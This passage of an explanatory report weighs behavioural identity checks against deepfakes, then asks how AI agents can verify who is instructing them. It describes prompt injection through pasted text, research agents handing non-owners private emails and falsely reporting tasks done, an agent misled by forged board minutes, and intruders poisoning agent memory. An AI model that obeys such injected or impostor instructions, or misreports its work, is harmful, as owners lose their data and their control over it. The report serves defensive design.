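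A small difference in average scores can produce a large difference in errors. In the earlier example of the politician who fell ill, a threshold of 64 rejected about 5 per cent of genuine recordings, which averaged 80. For a group that averaged 74 with the same spread, it would reject 16 per cent. Adjusting for each person, as POI-Forensics does, would even out the false rejections but might let through more fakes of people in the second group.

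### Illness and disability

Illness can change the habits a model relies on, as President Bongo's stroke probably did. Some conditions also vary from day to day, and a model that allows for both good and bad days makes forgery easier.

NVIDIA's system for identifying who is driving an avatar did worse with people who showed little emotion. It may also work less well for people with Parkinson's disease, which can make the face less expressive, but the finding did not come from a test of patients.

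Impersonation checks can also wrongly flag people who use assistive technology. Some people who lose their speech use a synthetic copy of their former voice. A general detector should flag that voice as synthetic, and a voice profile may reject it too, even though the words are theirs. Someone with dyslexia may rely on an AI assistant to rewrite emails, which may then fail an authorship test. If an organisation treats a mismatch as suspected fraud, these people will have to prove who they are more often than their colleagues. They need another way to prove their identity, such as a call-back or a code.

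### Should leaders come first?

The argument for starting with leaders is that one fake could do exceptional damage. Soldiers might obey a false order to surrender, or investors might sell after a false announcement. Few people have that kind of influence. At ExposeAnyone's rate of under 15 minutes per person, one processor could train adapters for 1,000 leaders in less than 11 days. Collecting and checking their recordings would take much longer but would still be manageable.

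However, leaders are also the people best able to expose a fake without a model. Zelenskyy answered the fake surrender video on Instagram, and news media around the world reported his reply. A private person who denies a fake may reach only a few friends. Behavioural models add most when a leader can't be reached or people no longer trust the leader's word, which narrows the case for modelling leaders.

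General measures also help people who have not been enrolled. An FBI team that works with banks to freeze stolen money handled 3,900 incidents in 2025 and froze $679 million of the $1.16 billion that criminals had tried to take. Another FBI operation warned 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, 78 per cent of whom did not know they were being cheated. The FBI estimates that the warnings saved them $226 million. Most of these cases may not have involved deepfakes, but the measures work the same way whether a criminal has copied a celebrity's face or invented an adviser.

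Models of a few hundred leaders would be fairly cheap, so there is a reasonable case for building them. But they should not take money or attention away from payment checks and the removal of sexual deepfakes, because those address harms that already affect large numbers of people.

### Who may declare a recording false?

A politician has a reason to call a damaging recording fake. On YouTube, the person depicted or their representative can file a likeness claim, and the uploader can dispute it on four grounds: the person consented; the video is parody, satire or in the public interest; it is not altered or made with AI; or the person does not appear in it (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*).

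The third ground protects genuine recordings in principle, but the August announcement gives no deadline for reviewing disputes and does not say whether a human will always review them. If a genuine recording stayed blocked for the last week of an election campaign, restoring it afterwards would be little use to voters. Proving that a recording is genuine could also be risky for a whistleblower, because the original file may reveal who made it.

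YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* promises to protect criticism of the powerful, including parody and satire of world leaders. Music Business Worldwide's *You can now make takedown requests for AI-generated YouTube videos* reported in 2024 that reviewers would also consider whether a video showed a public figure committing a crime or endorsing a candidate. That can count in favour of removal if the video is a convincing fake, so the decision still depends on whether YouTube believes it is one. The public cannot easily check how politicians use the tool. Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported that YouTube declined to say who was taking part when it started its pilot for officials, even when asked specifically about President Trump.

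Whoever controls enrolment could also use a behavioural model to cast doubt on a genuine recording. Suppose that a politician's office supplies only formal speeches as reference material, and someone then leaks a recording of a private conversation. The model may well reject it. The Obama model showed this weakness when it was trained on his weekly addresses and performed close to chance on his interviews. The office could then publish a technically correct test result that provides almost no evidence about whether the recording is genuine.

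Neither the politician's office nor an opponent should choose the reference set or announce the verdict alone. An independent laboratory could do both if it published the settings its recordings came from and how often it wrongly rejects genuine recordings from settings like the disputed one. Whoever released the disputed recording should be able to have a second expert repeat the test, under an agreement to keep the template private. The restricted release of the Zelenskyy model allows some outside checking, but it would not give access to a blogger or an opposition party accused of spreading a fake.

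## Could an AI system use such a model to check who is instructing it?

Impersonators can target software as well as people. An AI agent is a program, built on a language model, that can do things such as send emails, move files or make payments. It should follow the instructions of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. Those instructions usually reach it as plain text or speech, so anyone who can get a message to the agent can try to impersonate its principal.

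An agent that handles someone's correspondence already has plenty of their writing to compare new messages with, so a behavioural model seems a natural defence. However, the agent needs to know more than who wrote a message.

### Sender, authority and control

Before acting on an instruction, an agent must check who sent it, whether that person is allowed to give it, and whether someone else is controlling the account or device it came from. In a hypothetical case, an agent works for Maria, who owns a small company. Her accountant asks it for the personnel files. He is who he says he is, but Maria may never have allowed him to see them. A thief then uses Maria's unlocked laptop to ask for the same files. The request comes from her account and she has the authority to make it, but she didn't write it.

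Writing style could help the agent notice the thief, but it can't show what the accountant is allowed to ask for. Maria decides that, and the agent has to look up her decision.

### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, bases a message's authority on how it arrives. The application gives each message a role, which the model cannot change. System messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from whoever built the application, and user messages from the person using it. If they conflict, system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages, and a few fixed rules outrank them all. Quoted text, attachments, images and tool outputs, such as a web page the model has opened, have no authority by default, so the model should treat any instructions in them as information.

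A user who claims to be the developer therefore still has only a user's authority. But the roles do not identify the human behind them. If a thief signs in as Maria, the application will label the thief's messages as the user's. Similarly, the Model Spec says that a model that developers reach through OpenAI's programming interface can't determine whether there is a separate end user. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) adds that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the current interaction.

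OpenAI's closest rule to an identity check covers instructions of unclear origin. In one of its examples, a user pastes in an article about productivity and asks for an email summarising it. The pasted text ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should write the summary but not run the search, and should ask whether the user wants it done. More generally, OpenAI wants its models to ask before taking any potentially harmful action when they can't tell where an instruction came from.

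The company calls the document a target and says its models do not fully meet it yet. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) summarise an August 2026 update and mention no change to the levels of authority.

### Agents that obeyed strangers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents behave when people other than their owners can also send them messages. The six agents had email accounts, file storage and access to a private chat server, and twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, which newer models have since replaced.

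When people other than the owner asked two of the agents to run commands, transfer files and retrieve private emails, the agents complied with most requests that were not obviously harmful. Another agent, under pressure from a supposed deadline, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails and then the full text of nine. A fourth agent refused to reveal a social security number when someone asked for it directly, but handed over the whole email that contained it.

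A behavioural model would not have helped in these cases, because the researchers weren't pretending to be the owner and the agents could already tell that the requests came from someone else. The agents needed a firm rule about what people other than the owner may ask for, preferably one that ordinary software enforces whatever the language model decides.

In one test involving a false owner, the agent caught the impostor in one channel by checking the account's user ID, but accepted a false owner in a new channel. Checking the ID every time would have been simpler and more reliable than analysing the impostor's prose.

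Shapira and colleagues wanted to show that such failures happen and did not estimate how often. The agents also resisted some attacks, and one refused to help forge the sender of an email.

Forged documents can also mislead an agent about who has authority. In late 2025 the Wall Street Journal tested an agent called Claudius, which ran a vending business in the paper's newsroom with a second agent, Seymour, as chief executive. To Vima reports that a woman in the newsroom gave Claudius an official-looking document and fake board minutes, according to which the board had suspended Seymour's powers and stopped all sales for profit. Claudius told Seymour, which accepted the claim, and everything became free. Anthropic and Andon, two companies involved in the test, said Claudius might have gone wrong because its working memory had filled up with too many instructions and too much history.

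A style check on the woman's messages could have confirmed that she wrote them. The agents needed a reliable record of who was on the board and a way to ask those people whether they had voted.

### Can a language model recognise its owner?

An agent might not need separate authorship software to detect someone posing as its owner. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave language models a single text and asked who had written it, without providing web access, a list of candidates or writing samples. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, named the reviewer of 55 per cent of 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from a machine-learning conference. The reviews came from 3,342 people, and the organisers had never published them. The model also identified the username behind 31 per cent of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

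These results are strong for a task with countless possible answers, but they depend on how much of the person's writing was in the model's training data. In five repeats of the Reddit test, Fable 5.2 was right every time for 93 per cent of comments by the 39 users it rated most familiar. For users it rated completely unfamiliar, the figure was 0.4 per cent. Most people who use an agent are probably closer to the unfamiliar group.

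Fable 5.2 also did better on longer stories, identifying the author in 14 per cent of those under 500 words and 43 per cent of those over 4,000, with about 30 stories in each group. A command to an agent may be only a dozen words long.

An agent's task would be easier in one respect, because it could compare a message with its owner's earlier ones. Desai and colleagues did not test this. Their closest test gave Fable 5.2 the names of 3,672 possible reviewers, which raised its accuracy on 2,000 of the reviews from 55 to 76 per cent, but they told it that the author was on the list. An agent would need a threshold to catch strangers, and the study doesn't show how often such a threshold would reject the owner.

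The models also relied heavily on content. Among published peer reviews from other fields, Fable 5.2 identified 80 per cent of reviewers who cited their own work and 17 per cent of those who didn't. An intruder can supply such clues by mentioning the owner's current project or a colleague's name.

A more basic problem is that an AI system may identify the writer from account details instead of the text. This emerged by accident early in the study, during a test run through Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers. The model quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that the account holder had written. For nearly all the later tests, the researchers used a connection that kept personal account details away from the model. A working agent normally has access to those details. It may attribute a message to Maria because her name is on the account, in which case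 a thief with her password would pass. The check should therefore run separately and be given only the text and the reference set.

Dedicated authorship software avoids that problem but still makes errors. Gupta and Ishihara used LUAR, the style embedding described earlier, to measure the distance between reviews of about 700 words. Reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and reviews by different people were 0.37 apart. The best threshold for separating the two groups was 0.26, but they overlapped even at that length of text. Gemini 3 Pro's imitations were 0.30 from the real author's reviews on average, so raising the threshold to 0.30 to reduce false rejections of the owner would let many more imitations through.

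### Voice and typing rhythm

Some smart speakers learn the voices of a household so that each person hears their own calendar or music. A mistake there does little harm. Hong and colleagues found that good clones can pass the same check, so it would be a poor way to authorise a payment. An agent that stores its owner's voice messages also holds the recordings a forger needs to clone their voice.

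Typing rhythm is harder to learn from stored messages. Software can measure how long someone holds down each key and how long they wait before pressing the next, then compare these times with the owner's usual ones. A sent folder doesn't contain these timings, so an intruder who has read all of Maria's mail still doesn't know how she types. Text pasted from a chatbot has no typing rhythm, which would be unusual for an owner who normally types.

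However, the application has to record the timings as the person types, because the finished text does not contain them. An agent that receives instructions by email therefore cannot measure them. Owners also dictate, paste, accept suggested words and switch from a laptop to a phone, and each of these could cause a false rejection. Malicious software on the owner's computer could record the timings and reproduce them.

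### What would it cost to check 100 instructions a day?

Suppose Maria sends her agent 100 instructions a day, and a style check rejects 10 per cent of her genuine messages. After each rejection, the agent stops and asks her to confirm on her phone. If it checks every instruction, it interrupts her 10 times a day. If only three of the 100 are high-stakes, such as a payment, a change of password or a permanent deletion, checking just those three interrupts her about once every three days.

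Frequent interruptions also weaken security. OpenAI warns that if an assistant keeps asking users to confirm trivial actions, they may get into the habit of approving everything. After nine false alarms, Maria might approve the tenth request without noticing that it came from an intruder.

Suppose an intruder has Maria's password and orders a single payment. Assume the check flags 80 per cent of messages that intruders write in their own style, but only 15 per cent of messages by an AI that has read her mail. Maria, we also assume, always refuses a payment she did not order. The table compares three rules for high-stakes instructions.

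| Rule | Confirmations a day | Chance that the payment succeeds, intruder's own style | Chance that the payment succeeds, AI that has read her mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Ask if the style does not match | 0.3 | 20% | 85% |
| Always ask | 3 | 0% | 0% |

The style check stops four in five payments requested by an intruder who makes no effort to imitate Maria, and it rarely interrupts her. It is nearly useless against the AI, stopping 15 per cent of the forged instructions, hardly more than the 10 per cent of genuine ones it stops by mistake.

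Real rates for short commands could be quite different, but the comparison between the rules depends little on the exact numbers. Asking every time means fewer than three extra confirmations a day for Maria, and it works equally well against both intruders as long as they don't also control her phone. A style check is therefore a poor substitute for confirming payments.

The model could be more useful for instructions that are too common to confirm every time but could still do some harm, such as sharing a file or writing to a new contact. If Maria sends ten of these a day, checking them with the model adds about one interruption a day. Most alarms would still be false because intruders are rare, so the system should respond to an alarm by asking a question rather than locking the account.

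### When the style is right but the order is not

Some instructions are harder to check than others, which the example ignores. "Pay Friday's invoice" contains almost no style. Pooling commands can help, since 21 commands of a dozen words each provide the roughly 250 words needed for a reliable test. A running check might then detect someone who had taken over the account for an afternoon. But if an intruder gave only one order after 20 genuine commands, the check might miss it, because about 95 per cent of the pooled text would be Maria's.

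People could copy the style of short messages before they had AI to help them. Gupta and Ishihara cite the Danielle Jones and Jenny Nicholl cases, in which the perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' names and deliberately copied small features of the victims' writing.

A principal may also let other people write for them. If Maria's secretary sends half of Maria's instructions, a model of Maria's style will reject many of them. Enrolling the secretary prevents these false alarms, but the check will then also accept an order that the secretary had no right to give. An AI assistant causes a similar problem by making different people's messages more alike. In the study by Desai and colleagues, a detector classed 770 of 1,559 published peer reviews as AI-generated, and language models could name the reviewer for only 1 to 4 per cent of those.

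A message can match the owner's style perfectly without being an instruction. Maria might ask her agent to proofread a letter telling her bank to close an account. The letter sounds like her, but she only wants the agent to correct the spelling. An intruder could also find an old message in which she wrote "yes, go ahead and send it" and paste it under a new request. Like the callers who seem to have reused Klitschko's interview, the intruder would be replaying genuine material, and a style check can't show when Maria wrote it.

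Style might be more useful for finding where the owner's own words stop. In OpenAI's example of the pasted article, the user's request and the article would probably differ in style, even though both arrived in one message. Under the Model Spec, models should already work out where pasted text begins and ends, and treat it as if the user had put it in quotation marks. A change of style could help them do that without anyone having to prove their identity.

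The most serious objection is that the agent stores what a forger needs. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested kept daily logs and a long-term memory. A record of the owner's past commands is probably better material for imitating new commands than even a large collection of formal emails. Someone who gets into the account could ask the agent to write the forgery. These agents could also edit their own memory files, so an intruder might persuade one to add false examples to the reference set. The template and reference set therefore must be stored where the agent can't read or change them.

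A model may be able to imitate its owner without the owner's files if the owner is well known online. Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the usernames of 565 Reddit users and had it write two comments in the style of each. They then asked the same model who had written the comments. For 74 of the 166 users whom it both rated as familiar and recognised from their real comments, it attributed at least one imitation to the intended person. It did so for none of the 149 users whom it neither rated as familiar nor recognised. Because the model was judging its own imitations, other readers might not have been fooled. Even so, models seem able to imitate the same people they can recognise without reference samples, and to do so without such samples.

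### Signatures, passkeys and second channels

Cryptographic checks do not depend on how the owner writes. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes that a person issue a digital authorisation to a particular agent. A website or another agent could then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent acting for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

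Such an authorisation relies on a digital signature, as signed provenance records do. The owner's device signs with a secret number called a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Reading ten years of Maria's emails would not help an intruder work out her private key.

*Binding Agent ID* (2025) sets out how the owner would sign. The agent's software drafts a credential that names the owner, the agent and the task, limits what the agent may do and gives an expiry date. It then uses biometrics to check that the person present is the owner, and signs the credential with the owner's private key only after this check. Because the owner has to be present, a message in the owner's style is not enough.

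A broad permission remains risky because someone who misleads the agent can do anything the permission allows. Some designs therefore tie each approval to a single operation. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* surveys such methods and describes one called SUDP.

The 2026 survey describes a scheme in which the user approves a standard description of one operation, while a separate custodian holds the passwords. The custodian checks the approval and carries out only the operation that matches it. If a hidden instruction in a web page caused the agent to change the recipient of a payment, the payment would no longer match the approval.

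*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a similar link in Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the owner's signed approval to the contents of the transaction. In the paper's own protocol, each credential works only once, so an intruder can't reuse an old approval as they could an old email. The protocol also looks up what an agent may do in the same organisational record that covers human delegates. Such a record could settle whether Maria's accountant may see the personnel files, or whether a board has really suspended its chief executive.

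A passkey uses the same kind of key to sign in to an account. The owner unlocks it with a fingerprint, a face scan or a PIN, and the device signs a fresh challenge from the website. Signing in this way involves no password that a fraudster could trick the owner into revealing. But a passkey that Maria used at nine o'clock does not show who is typing at noon. If she leaves her laptop unlocked, a thief can give instructions from her authenticated account. Asking for the passkey again before a payment prevents the thief from making one.

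To confirm an instruction on a second channel, the agent sends a request to another device or account, such as Maria's phone, and waits for her answer. This check fails if the intruder controls that channel too, so an email is a poor way to confirm an instruction from someone who may have broken into the mailbox. The request should take the amount and recipient from the payment system, not from the agent's summary. *Agents of Chaos* describes several cases in which agents reported completing a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

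The table shows how the methods deal with the problems in Maria's company.

| Method | Stranger with her password | Thief at her unlocked laptop | Accountant without permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style check | Sometimes stops them | Sometimes stops them | No help |
| Passkey at sign-in only | Stops them if no password can replace it | No help | No help |
| Signed approval of each action | Stops them | Stops them if signing needs her fingerprint, face or PIN | Stops him if the system checks a record of permissions |
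| Confirmation on her phone | Stops them | Stops them unless they have the phone too | Stops him if the request goes to Maria |

### A reason to ask for proof

Behaviour is too weak for an agent to treat as proof of identity. A forger can imitate the owner better by reading more of their messages, and the owner can't replace their style after a leak as they could replace a key. A match between a message and the owner's usual behaviour should never give the message more authority than it already has from the account, the signature or the record of permissions. A mismatch can reasonably reduce that authority until the owner confirms the instruction.

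IdentityMailer worked much like this in 2014, requesting a code from the sender's phone when an email looked suspicious. An agent could go further and continue with the harmless parts of a task while it waits. If Maria's style doesn't match, it could draft the email she asked for but not send it until she uses her passkey. A false alarm, for example because she is ill, dictating or letting a chatbot write for her, would then delay her by a few seconds.

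Ordinary security controls should come before a behavioural model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that application code check every action against the authenticated user's permissions, and that a human approve payments, credential use, data exports, access changes and destructive operations.

These controls leave a gap that a behavioural model could help fill. A thief at Maria's unlocked laptop might spend an hour asking the agent to summarise contracts and look up salaries. These requests are all within Maria's permissions, and none is serious enough to need her approval. But the thief would type enough for a check of writing style or typing rhythm to have some chance of detecting the impersonation, and the agent could then ask for a fingerprint before answering anything else.
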